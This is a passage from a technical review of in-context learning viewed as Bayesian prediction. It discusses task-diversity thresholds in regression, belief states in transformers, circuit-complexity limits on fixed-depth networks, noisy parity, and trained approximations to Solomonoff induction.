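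These results show that networks in the middle of the range had not fully converged. The network trained on 128 tasks did well on new tasks after 15,000 steps but lost that ability with more training.

The evidence for long task lists conflicts. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute the claim that networks above the threshold move only towards ridge regression. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network moved closer to both predictors over 100,000 steps, but it approached the discrete estimator faster. Since it cannot converge to both, they expect it to move away from ridge regression eventually, perhaps after very long training.

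This weakens the argument based on the network's movement toward ridge regression during training, because a network could approach ridge regression and later move toward a different predictor. It does not show that the network later moves away. Raventós and colleagues measured the absolute distance to ridge regression, and that distance was also still falling in these runs by Wurgaft and colleagues.

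The optimiser's settings also matter. With a constant learning rate, Wurgaft and colleagues' networks often levelled off before matching the discrete estimator. Lowering the rate during training brought some of them closer to it, but the effect was fragile. In one regression experiment, it appeared with 500 warm-up steps and disappeared with 5,000. A network can evidently fall short of the discrete estimator for reasons unrelated to the list of training tasks.

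A fixed set of training prompts can produce a similar rise in test error. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports that the test loss of a one-layer transformer with linear attention rose during training with 10 prompts and fell steadily with 100. The rise came from overfitting the prompts, which the other experiments prevent by using fresh inputs and noise.

### A preference for the simpler predictor

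Wurgaft and colleagues propose that the networks approach ridge regression first because training trades loss against complexity. A description of the discrete estimator must include the whole list, so it grows with $M$, while ridge regression uses the same short formula for every list. Incomplete convergence does not explain why the networks approach ridge regression first.

They model the network's forecast as a weighted average of the two predictors. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of the discrete estimator are

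$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta C.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the discrete estimator's advantage in training loss, and $\Delta C$ is its extra complexity penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor and raising the compressed size to a fitted power β. The model has only three fitted parameters, α, β and γ.

For short lists, $\Delta C$ is small, and the network learns the discrete estimator almost immediately. For medium lists, the penalty outweighs the loss term early in training but not later, so the network temporarily approaches ridge regression. For long lists, $\Delta L$ shrinks and $\Delta C$ grows as $M$ increases, and the model predicts that the time to the switch grows faster than $M$. Raventós and colleagues measured slower growth, so a break in that trend does not rule out a later return to the discrete estimator.

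The model fits the networks' predictions in linear regression very well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 across conditions. However, the size of a compressed file is a crude measure of what is hard for a transformer to learn, and some of the model's flexibility comes from β.

Carroll and colleagues provide more direct evidence about complexity by measuring it in the trained networks. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, is a kind of effective parameter count. It is low if many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. Among networks that had learned the discrete estimator, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number where the temporary approach began. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly levelled off, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only partly implemented the discrete estimator.

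Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues. This fits a preference for simpler solutions, but stronger weight decay also left the networks further from ridge regression.

### Whether the network is too small

Both accounts of complexity imply that the network eventually matches the discrete estimator, however long the list of training tasks is, if it can represent that estimator. A network with limited capacity might not be able to.

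Raventós and colleagues found that making the four-layer network deeper or wider raised its threshold, so larger networks memorised longer lists of tasks. Widening the eight-layer network made no difference. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider feed-forward layers increased memorisation. Their model accounts for this with a lower β, so we cannot tell from the effect of width alone whether a larger network can store more tasks or is only penalised less for storing them.

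Storage seems unlikely to be the limit, because a list of 256 tasks contains 2,048 numbers and the network of Carroll and colleagues had 2.65 million parameters. The discrete estimator also has to compare the context with every listed vector in a single pass, which may be harder than storing them. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds in these experiments too. Carroll and colleagues also consider two other possible causes, insufficient training and networks losing the ability to learn towards the end of a run, but reach no firm conclusion.

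The best evidence for a capacity limit comes from a related problem. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on a fixed list of $K$ ten-state Markov chains. The networks first learned symbol frequencies. Above one threshold in $K$, they learned to use transition counts, which work on any chain, before they could memorise the list. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between two circuits during training.

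They then measured how long the general rule lasted before memorisation replaced it. This time grew roughly as $1/(K^*-K)^2$, which becomes infinite at a second threshold $K^*$. They suggest that above $K^*$ the network keeps the general rule indefinitely because it can't reliably encode and retrieve the individual chains. If regression works the same way, training speed explains the departure for medium lists and realizability explains it for long ones. Nobody has yet found such a limit in a regression experiment, or shown a regression network above the threshold returning to the discrete estimator.

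### Why missing the optimum helped on new tasks

Failure to minimise the training loss usually makes a network worse, but here it left the network near the right predictor for tasks it was not trained on. The example with slopes +1 and −1 shows how this can happen.

After one example at $x=1$, the discrete estimate is $\tanh(4y)$, which rises steeply from −1 to +1 as $y$ increases. Suppose a learner can only output a multiple of $y$. When tasks are drawn from the list, the product of the slope and $y$ averages 1 and $y^2$ averages 1.25, so the best multiple is $1/1.25=0.8$. For $y=0.5$ this gives 0.4, the same as the ridge estimate.

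The same is true in general. For given inputs, the best estimator that is linear in the outputs depends only on the mean and covariance of the tasks. If the listed vectors have mean zero and the same covariance as the Gaussian distribution, this estimator is ridge regression. Long random lists nearly meet this condition. The discrete estimator then reduces to ridge regression when a learner drops the details that identify individual tasks.

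*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) developed this idea for kernel regression, which learns how to combine fixed features of its input. As the number of samples grows, the models first learn the mean of the listed tasks, then polynomial terms up to degree three, which approximate ridge regression. They learn higher-degree terms last, and these pull the estimate towards the nearest listed task. With 16 tasks in five dimensions, the theory matched experiments with up to 50,000 samples, and it predicts full memorisation with enough data.

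They also report that, with the number of tasks held fixed, transformers memorised much later when the list's higher-order statistics were closer to a Gaussian's. This suggests that long lists help partly because their statistics look more Gaussian. The Laplace experiment is harder to explain this way. Its best predictor on new tasks is not ridge regression, so a network that used only means and covariances would fall short of it. Yet more training above the threshold kept improving performance on new tasks.

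Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the network departs from the posterior for its training distribution. In the Gaussian experiments, though, its predictions stay close to the posterior mean for a different prior. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the non-Bayesian part is the training process, which fails to reach the better solution.

The benefit of departing from the optimum depends on which tasks people want the network to handle. The network predicts worse on the listed tasks, so if future tasks came only from the list, a network that reached the optimum would be better. The benefit also depends on the new tasks resembling the listed ones in mean and covariance. If all the listed slopes were near +1, dropping the list's fine detail would leave a predictor centred on +1, which would be a poor starting point for a slope of −3.

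### The gap to the Bayes predictor and the error that remains

A network has two gaps, one for each candidate prior. In the one-slope example, the two priors' estimates differ by about 0.56, so using the wrong one adds the square of that difference, 0.32, to the expected squared error. The rest of each entry in the table is the posterior variance, which is 0.07 under the list prior and 0.20 under the Gaussian prior.

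Wakayama and Suzuki use this split into Bayes gap and posterior variance. They also show that when the training data mix several types of task, such as linear and sparse regression, uncertainty about the type decays exponentially as the number of examples grows. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the particular rule, and they bound it by the minimax risk for that type, which is the lowest worst-case error any method can guarantee.

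For a limited list of training tasks, their bound on the Bayes gap would imply convergence to the discrete estimator as the training data grow. The bound assumes that the network minimises the training loss, so it does not apply to the experiments above the threshold, where the networks did not find the minimiser.

### When more layers help

The posterior variance also helps explain when depth matters. After an example at $x=1$, the variance of the slope under the Gaussian prior is 0.20 whatever the output was. Under the list of +1 and −1, the remaining variance depends on the output. It is 0.07 if $y=0.5$ and 1 if $y=0$, since an output of zero is equally likely under both slopes.

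*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) builds a theory on this difference. In the transformers it studies, each layer pools a limited number of statistics from the examples. Raj and Reddy compared networks that gather the same total number of statistics, either all in one layer or a few at a time over several layers. Extra layers can help if the results from earlier layers change which statistic is worth gathering next.

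For Gaussian priors, Raj and Reddy proved that several layers cannot beat one under the same total budget. The best statistics are those along the directions in which the rules vary most, and the network can fix them before processing any examples. Trained one-layer and multilayer networks reached about the same error.

They then constructed a prior in which each rule is a path through a binary tree. The component at the root is positive or negative, and its sign determines which component matters next. A deep network can proceed as follows:

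1. Measure the component at the root.
2. Use its sign to choose a branch, and measure the component at the start of that branch.
3. Repeat in each layer until the budget runs out.

A single layer has to choose all its measurements in advance, so most of them may concern branches the rule does not use. It can combine components from many branches into one statistic, but noise then limits how far down the tree it can identify the path. For a tree eight levels deep, Raj and Reddy estimated that noise limits the combined measurement to about 2.8 levels and the step-by-step method to about 5.6.

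Trained deep networks beat the best single-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could compute. To check that the layers routed their measurements, Raj and Reddy replaced the later layers' choices with those from another rule. The error rose sharply if the other rule was on a distant branch and the replacement began early, but it hardly rose if the rules were close.

The tree prior is itself a list of 256 rules, so the result may help explain why depth raised the threshold in the small networks of Raventós and colleagues. The connection is only suggestive, because their list of random vectors has no tree structure for the layers to follow. Even with the tree prior, the deep networks had higher error than the step-by-step strategy. Raj and Reddy ruled out a shortage of examples and limited capacity in the feed-forward blocks as causes of the remaining gap.

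## Hidden states: posteriors that a fixed-depth network may be unable to compute

In Raj and Reddy's tree, each measurement determined the next one, but the tree was only eight levels deep. In a hidden Markov model, the chain of dependent steps can be as long as the sequence. The model has a state that changes at random from one step to the next, and a predictor receives only symbols whose probabilities depend on that state. In an ordinary Markov chain, the recent symbols are the state.

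A predictor that knows every probability in the model must therefore still infer the hidden state. Its posterior over the hidden states, given the symbols so far, is called the belief state.

### Updating a belief

Suppose someone flips one of two coins, whose chances of heads are 0.8 and 0.2. They pick the starting coin at random, and before each later flip they swap coins with probability 0.1. An observer sees the flips but not the swaps.

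Let $T(s\mid s')$ be the probability of moving from state $s'$ to state $s$, and $E(x\mid s)$ the probability that state $s$ produces symbol $x$. The exact belief after symbol $x_t$ is

$$b_t(s)=\frac{E(x_t\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s\mid s')\,b_{t-1}(s')}{\sum_r E(x_t\mid r)\sum_{s'}T(r\mid s')\,b_{t-1}(s')}.$$

If the first flip is heads, the belief in the 0.8 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose the second flip is tails. The update then has three steps:

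1. Mix the old belief by the transition probabilities. The 0.8 coin now has probability $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$.
2. Multiply by the likelihood of tails. This gives $0.74\times0.2=0.148$ for the 0.8 coin and $0.26\times0.8=0.208$ for the other.
3. Normalise. The new belief in the 0.8 coin is $0.148/0.356\approx0.416$.

The forecast for heads on the third flip is then about 0.46. After tails followed by heads, it would be 0.54. Both orders would give 0.5 if the coin never changed, but here the order matters, so the counts of heads and tails are no longer enough to compute the forecast.

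Each belief depends on the one before it. A recurrent network can compute the beliefs in order, with one update per symbol. A transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so it can't use a separate layer for each update once the sequence has more symbols than the network has layers.

A fixed-depth network may not need to compute the exact posterior, because in many sources the influence of old observations fades. In the coin example, each mixing step shrinks any difference in the log odds by at least a fifth. Changing a flip 50 places back therefore changes the current log odds by less than 0.0001, so a predictor that reads only recent flips is almost exact.

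Grouping the updates also reduces the number of sequential steps. For each symbol $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving between each pair of states and emitting $x$. The belief after a sequence is proportional to the starting belief multiplied by $T^{(x_1)}T^{(x_2)}\cdots T^{(x_n)}$. A parallel computer can multiply neighbouring pairs of matrices, then pairs of the results, and so on. For 1,024 symbols this takes ten rounds instead of 1,024. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the sequence, so a fixed number of layers may be too few for long sequences.

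### Belief states inside trained transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for exact beliefs in a transformer's activations. They trained it on Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the points that exact updating can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the last layer to the three probabilities, and the mapped points closely resembled the fractal.

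The resemblance held when they fitted the map on only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the linear map did not create the fractal by itself.

In Mess3, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief, so any accurate network must represent the belief in some form. A second source was a harder test because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-symbol forecast. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats. An observer who has just read the first bit of a group must forecast 1/2 for the second, whatever the first was, but needs the first bit to predict the third.

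Shai and colleagues found these distinctions in the transformer too. Distances between its representations of beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol forecasts ($R^2 = 0.31$). The map worked only on the activations of all layers together. The last layer alone had lost some of the distinctions, probably because it is used only for the next forecast, while later positions can still use the earlier layers' activations.

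### How attention approximates the update

An attention layer adds up contributions from earlier positions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what belief updating becomes under this restriction. Each symbol makes its own correction to the starting belief, as if it were the only evidence:

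$$\Pr(s_t)+\sum_{i\le t}\big[\Pr(s_t\mid x_i)-\Pr(s_t)\big].$$

For the two coins, a head on the current flip adds 0.3 to the belief in the 0.8 coin, and a head one flip earlier adds 0.24. After heads and then tails, the sum is $0.5+0.24-0.3=0.44$, close to the exact belief of 0.416. After two heads, the sum is 1.04, which is too large to be a probability, while the exact belief is 0.919. The sum differs from the exact belief because it adds a fixed amount for each flip, while the effect of a flip on the exact belief depends on the other flips.

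Piotrowski and colleagues found this kind of sum in a one-layer transformer trained on a version of Mess3. In that version, theory predicts that a symbol's influence shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with each step back. The trained attention weights decayed at almost this rate and hardly depended on which symbols occurred. Just after attention, the activations formed a fractal unlike that of the exact beliefs, and the feed-forward layer then turned it into one that matched the exact beliefs.

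For some other settings of Mess3, a symbol's influence changes sign with every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern, but the transformer can by combining several heads.

### How large the errors are

A matching shape does not show how large the amortisation gap is. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, compared trained networks numerically with exact predictors on four tasks. One task used a hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. Each sequence had newly drawn transition and emission tables, encoded in a header at its start. The network therefore did not have to infer the source, but it had to apply tables it had never seen.

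The main measure of error was the average difference in entropy between the network's forecasts and the exact ones. A nine-layer transformer trained on sequences of 20 observations had an error of 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 and 0.0288 bits on sequences of 50.

Entropy measures only how spread out a forecast is. Forecasts of 80% heads and 80% tails have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the forecasts directly. They report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any event. The two averages can't both be right, because a KL divergence that small limits the average total variation distance to about 0.007. Either figure would still indicate a close match.

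The smooth rise in error beyond 20 observations is consistent with a simple rule that combines only the last ten or so observations. Such a rule would often be nearly exact, because the influence of older observations usually fades quickly in hidden Markov models with random tables of this size. Agarwal and colleagues instead take the rise as strong evidence that the transformer learned a recursive algorithm that works at any position, but its nine layers cannot perform 50 dependent updates one after another.

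They also trained a variant without attention in the top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at 20 observations but 1.79 bits at 50. Two networks can therefore both perform well at the training length and differ greatly beyond it.

The other tasks needed different kinds of inference. In the matching task, the network learned a random one-to-one matching of 20 symbols from examples, so each revealed pair ruled out one possible answer for the rest. In the recall task, it read a list of pairs and then had to complete some of them. In linear regression with three weights, the transformer's KL divergence from the exact forecast was 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 nats for a feed-forward network of similar size.

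Agarwal and colleagues compared four architectures. Mamba is a recurrent network whose memory update is linear, with coefficients that depend on the current input.

| Architecture | Matching, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov model, entropy error (bits) | Recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
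| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

They conclude that LSTMs can gather evidence about something fixed but cannot keep a belief up to date as a state changes. The comparison is weak evidence for such a limit, because the setup alone can greatly affect the error. The transformer in the table has about 650 times the error of the tuned one, although the two are almost the same size.

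Like the exact algorithm, an LSTM updates its memory after every symbol, and Piotrowski and colleagues mention earlier work that found belief geometry in recurrent networks. Agarwal and colleagues qualify the LSTM's failure with the words "under our training protocol". Without a proof about what LSTMs can represent, it is better to treat the result as a failure to learn.

### A source that never forgets

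The argument that a fixed-depth network may be unable to compute some posteriors requires a source whose early symbols continue to affect predictions however long the sequence gets. One example is a source that starts with five differently coloured cups in a row, in a known order. At each step, it picks one of the 120 rearrangements at random, applies it to the cups and emits the rearrangement's name. After $n$ steps, it emits the final order of the cups.

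The hidden state is the current order, and the exact posterior always puts all its weight on one of the 120 possibilities. Updating it takes one look-up in a 120-by-120 table. Yet changing the first rearrangement always changes the final order. The exact predictor gives that order probability 1, while a predictor with no information about it gives it probability 1/120 and incurs a log loss of about 4.8 nats.

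The argument compares two classes of problems, which *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines in terms of circuits. $TC^0$ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. $NC^1$ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Everything in $TC^0$ is also in $NC^1$, and the reverse is the open question. The argument then runs as follows:

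1. To forecast the final order correctly for every $n$, a network must compute the combined effect of $n$ permutations of five objects.
2. David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is complete for $NC^1$. A method that solves it can solve every other problem in $NC^1$, after a simple translation of the input.
3. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, and with numbers whose length in bits grows at most logarithmically with the sequence, can compute only functions in $TC^0$. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) credits this bound to work by Merrill and Sabharwal.
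4. If such a transformer tracked the cups correctly at every length, all of $NC^1$ would therefore lie in $TC^0$.
5. So if the two classes differ, no such transformer exists.

The limit depends on the order of the steps mattering in a complicated way. If the source only turned a dial with five positions, a network could find the dial's position by adding up the turns and taking the remainder after division by five. Threshold gates can do this in constant depth, however long the sequence is. Rearrangements of four objects also break down into a few stages of this kind, but rearrangements of five do not.

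### From the hardest sequences to the average loss

Completeness concerns the hardest inputs and log loss averages over typical ones, but for this source typical sequences are hard too. We can turn any sequence of permutations into a uniformly random one by inserting a random permutation followed by its inverse between each neighbouring pair, adding one more random permutation at the end, and merging each original permutation with its new neighbours. If we know the last random permutation, we can recover the original answer from the new one.

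A circuit that was right on clearly more than half of random sequences could therefore be extended, with only a little extra depth, to solve every sequence by taking a majority vote over many such disguises. If $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ differ even when a separate circuit is allowed for each length, then at infinitely many lengths the transformer must give the true order a probability of at most 1/2 on about half of the sequences. Its average loss on the final symbol is then at least about 0.35 nats, while the exact predictor's is zero.

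The loss would be much smaller if the source revealed the order with a fixed probability at every step, because long stretches without a reveal would then be exponentially rare.

### What the impossibility argument assumes

The result concerns sequences of unbounded length. At any fixed length, a large enough network can track the cups exactly with modest depth. If each layer performs one round of pairwise combination, ten layers cover 1,024 rearrangements and thirty cover a billion. Other factors would limit a deep language model's input length long before depth did. However, training is not guaranteed to find a solution that tracks the cups exactly.

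The limits also depend on numerical precision, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) collects the known bounds. With constant precision and rounding after every operation, transformers fall into $AC^0$, a smaller class whose constant-depth circuits have no threshold gates. These circuits cannot compute parity, so such transformers cannot compute the posterior for a source with a single hidden bit that each symbol either flips or leaves alone. This result needs no unproved assumption. With logarithmic precision, a transformer can count the flips. Theorists conjecture that even then transformers cannot solve everything in $TC^0$, so the true limit may be tighter.

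Most complexity theorists expect $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ to differ, but the separation still appears to be unproved in early December 2026. AI systems settled many old questions in the field that autumn, including VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November. But Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof does not supply a technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

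Known lower bounds on threshold circuits are also far from what a separation would need. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, August 2026) proves that circuits with two layers of threshold gates need nearly $n^3$ wires to solve a certain problem. A separation would have to rule out circuits with any fixed number of layers and any polynomial number of wires, since $TC^0$ allows both.

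### Recurrence and written steps

A recurrent network that can distinguish 120 memory states can track the cups through a sequence of any length. It applies the same look-up after each symbol, so it doesn't need more layers or precision as the sequence grows. Realizability therefore holds, but training may still not find the look-up.

Some kinds of recurrence do not help. Mamba's memory update is linear so that computers can process all positions in parallel, and under similar limits on precision, this linearity puts standard versions of Mamba in $TC^0$ too. Mamba beat the transformer on the random hidden Markov models above, but the influence of the distant past fades in those sources, so the result is not evidence about the cups example.

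A transformer can also gain depth by writing down intermediate results. After each rearrangement, it could write the current order of the cups and read it back in the next pass. Each pass combines one order with one rearrangement, so $n$ passes perform $n$ dependent steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* describes earlier proofs that constant-size transformers can use this method to solve dynamic programming and arithmetic problems that constant-depth transformers cannot solve in one pass.

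But this changes the prediction problem. Ordinary training on the source scores forecasts that the network makes in a single pass, and the training sequences contain no running record of the cups. Someone would have to either add the record to the data, so that the state is no longer hidden, or let the network write freely before each forecast.

### Posteriors that take too long to compute

Any computer that can take one step at a time can easily track the cups, but step-by-step computation may not be enough for other sources. Suppose a source draws a new secret subset of the $n$ bit positions for each sequence and uses it for every example in that sequence. Each example has $n$ fair bits and a label. The label indicates whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd, except that the source flips it with probability 0.1.

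The hidden state here never changes, so the mixing step disappears. If a candidate subset agrees with $a$ labels and disagrees with $d$, its posterior weight is proportional to

$$0.9^{a}\,0.1^{d}.$$

The difficulty is that there are about $10^{30}$ candidate secrets for $n=100$. Each label carries at most 0.53 bits of information about the secret, so somewhat more than 190 examples are enough in principle to identify it. After that, the exact predictor assigns probability 0.9 to the correct parity, for an expected loss of 0.33 nats per label. A network that hasn't found the secret can do no better than assign probability 1/2 to each label value, for an expected loss of 0.69 nats.

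Without the noise, each example would be a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination would find the secret quickly. But elimination adds equations together, which compounds the errors that noise introduces. Cryptographers call the problem learning parity with noise and have long assumed that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

Under that assumption, no network of polynomial size can come close to the exact predictor for large $n$. If one did, anybody could find the secret by giving it the examples and comparing its forecasts for two queries that differ in a single bit. The forecasts would be about 0.9 and 0.1, in some order, if that bit belonged to the secret, and the same otherwise. Adding recurrence or written intermediate steps doesn't help if the number of steps is also polynomial. Because training may take any amount of time, the assumption has to hold even for algorithms that use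 the results of unlimited precomputation. The exact posterior is still computable in principle, unlike the mixture over all programs.

### The same parity with a single secret

If every training sequence uses the same secret, the failure becomes one of learning rather than realizability. A small network can then represent the exact predictor by storing the secret in its weights, computing the parity and assigning probability 0.9 to that value.

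But the training procedure now has to find the secret from noisy examples, which is the problem cryptographers assume is hard. If they are right, no efficient training method reaches the optimum, whether or not it uses gradients. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem on parity doesn't need this assumption, but it covers only one kind of gradient training on particular networks.

The difficulty also depends on the number of secret positions. With three secret positions out of 20, there are only 1,140 candidates, and an ordinary program can test them all. Boaz Barak and colleagues reported in 2022 that gradient training learns parities of a few bits in a number of steps close to the known lower limit.

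Events in 2026 give some reason for caution about hardness assumptions of this kind. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another standard assumption about which problems are hard. The news was better for lattice-based encryption, which also relies on noisy linear equations being hard to solve. Martin (2026) reported on 1 December in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of four new papers from Anthropic described quantum attacks that pose no immediate danger, and that the other three supported the security of such systems. Neither development settles whether noisy parity is hard.

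Researchers cannot run the exact predictor for large $n$, but they can estimate a network's amortisation gap by comparing the network with a predictor that knows the secret, which they can do because they drew the secret themselves. When $n=100$, the exact predictor would do almost as well as this informed predictor once a sequence contains several hundred examples. Nearly all of the network's remaining regret per label is then its amortisation gap.

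## Outputs of random programs: a target no network can reach exactly

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over every source that a computer program can simulate, with more weight on sources that have short programs. Predicting with this mixture is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can calculate its predictions exactly, so no network can either. Researchers can still train networks on samples from a cut-down version of the mixture, but they then have no exact answer to compare the networks with.

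### Weighting programs by length

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose someone feeds it fair coin flips as its program and records what it prints. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the probability that the output begins with $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $\ell(p)$ counts the bits that the machine $U$ has read by the time it prints $x$. Forecasts are ratios of these probabilities, as with any mixture.

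For example, suppose the sequence so far is 01 repeated ten times, and only two programs fit it. A 20-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 30-bit program prints 01 ten times and then only 1s. The shorter program has $2^{10}$ times the weight, so the predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is 1024/1025, or about 0.999.

If the shortest program for a source has $K$ bits, the source has a prior weight of roughly $2^{-K}$, so the mixture's regret is at most about $K$ bits. Each time the mixture gives the actual next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, it adds at least one bit of log loss. It can therefore make at most about $K$ such mistakes on a source that prints a fixed sequence.

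### Why no computer can run it

Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more and more programs for longer, so the estimate never falls. But a forecast is a ratio of two such numbers, so its estimate can rise or fall. It converges, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given moment.

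A cleverer algorithm would not help. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof, based on an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963, that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence:

1. Take any predictor that runs on a computer, and ask for its forecast of the first binary symbol.
2. Make the first symbol whichever one the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 or less.
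3. Ask for the next forecast, choose the next symbol in the same way, and continue forever.

The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. A program can print this sequence by running the predictor and printing the symbol it gives less probability at each step. Solomonoff's mixture therefore gives the sequence positive weight, and its total loss on the sequence is finite. The argument also covers neural networks, because a network running on a computer is a Turing machine, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes for language models.

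So exact realizability is impossible for networks of any size, though the proof gives little information about the size of the error. The obvious program for the sequence that causes the error contains the network's weights, or the code that trained them, and would be many thousands of bits long. The sequence therefore has a tiny prior probability and hardly affects the average loss at any practical length.

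### Sampling programs and cutting them off

Grau-Moya and colleagues made the target computable by limiting how long programs run and how much they print. Their programming language, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions. Two move a pointer along a row of memory cells, two raise or lower the number in the current cell, two open and close a loop, and one prints the number. Each cell holds one of 17 values. They wrote and ran each program at the same time:

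1. Start with 200 memory cells set to zero and an empty program.
2. Whenever execution reaches the end of the program, draw one of the seven instructions at random, add it and run it.
3. Ignore any loop ending that has no matching beginning, so that every program is valid.
4. Stop after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols.

A program prints 1s forever if it raises the first cell to 1, opens a loop, prints the cell and closes the loop. These four instructions have a probability of $7^{-4}$, or 1 in 2,401.

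As the limits on running time, program length and output grow, the distribution of outputs approaches Solomonoff's mixture. With the limits in place, a network could in principle match the exact predictor. Computing that predictor's forecasts by brute force is still infeasible, because there are about $10^{845}$ programs of the maximum length, 1,000 instructions.

Some programs print fewer than 256 symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues counted the loss only up to the end of each output, so the networks learned the probability of each symbol given that another symbol follows. The target is therefore a normalised version of the mixture, with next-symbol probabilities that add up to 1.

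### Drawing some programs more often

Only about 1 in 5,000 random programs produced an irregular pattern, so uniform sampling wastes most of the training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that programs can be sampled non-uniformly and the resulting mixture will still be exactly Solomonoff's mixture, for some other universal machine. This holds if a computer can calculate the sampling probabilities, every finite beginning of a program has positive probability, and the probability of any particular program shrinks to zero as it gets longer.

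They used this freedom to fit a sampler to the programs that had printed interesting sequences. The sampler draws each instruction based on the previous two, and it almost never follows an increase with a decrease, which would cancel it. The share of interesting outputs rose from 0.02% to 2.5%. They had not yet retrained the networks on this data, so their reported results come from networks trained on uniformly sampled programs.

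Sterkenburg had proved a similar theorem in 2017 and uses it to question the common claim that Solomonoff's mixture justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. If nearly any distribution over programs produces a universal mixture, then the mixture is reliable because it gives every computable source some weight, not because it favours short programs.

The size of that weight still matters a lot in training. Each network trained on 64 million uniform draws, in which a particular program of nine instructions would come up once or twice and one of ten instructions would probably not come up at all. To predict the output of longer programs, the networks had to generalise from shorter ones or from programs that behave similarly.

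### Results without an exact answer

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained the same five architectures they had used for variable-order Markov chains. The smallest transformer had two layers and vectors of 16 numbers, and the largest had six layers and vectors of 256. The recurrent networks ranged from one layer of 16 units to three layers of 128.

They could not measure the amortisation gap, so they measured accuracy and total log loss on 6,000 new program outputs. Accuracy is the share of symbols to which the network gave the highest probability, and all the networks did fairly well on it. Total log loss equals regret here, because each program always prints the same output and a predictor that knew the program would have zero loss.

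For comparison, the exact mixture's loss on an output is at most $\log_2 7\approx2.8$ bits per instruction in the program that produced the output, after redundant instructions are removed. This limit is about 11.2 bits for the program that prints 1s forever. The exact mixture's loss is lower than this because many other programs also print a run of 1s, and their weights add up.

Every network had a lower average loss than this limit, and larger networks generally did better. Since no predictor has a lower expected loss than the exact mixture, the result mainly shows that the limit is loose. The networks might be very close to the exact mixture or many bits away from it. Most of the sequences averaged over are also regular and easy to predict. Loss rose with program length, but it should also rise for the exact mixture, because longer programs have less prior weight.

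Sterkenburg has a more basic objection to describing such networks as approximations of Solomonoff induction. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and cut-offs that make the predictor count as an approximation. The description is informative only once the machine and cut-offs are fixed, as they are in these experiments. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that good prediction is consistent with Solomonoff-like induction but does not show that a predictor is performing it, because any capable predictor exploits visible regularities.

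### Transfer to other tasks

In formal-language theory, the Chomsky hierarchy sorts problems by the kind of memory they need. Checking whether a string has an even number of a's needs only a fixed number of states. Reversing a string needs a stack, and adding binary numbers of any length needs a tape the machine can read and rewrite. Grau-Moya and colleagues turned 15 such tasks into prediction problems by writing inputs and answers in one sequence. They scored only the predictions of the answers, since the inputs were mostly random.

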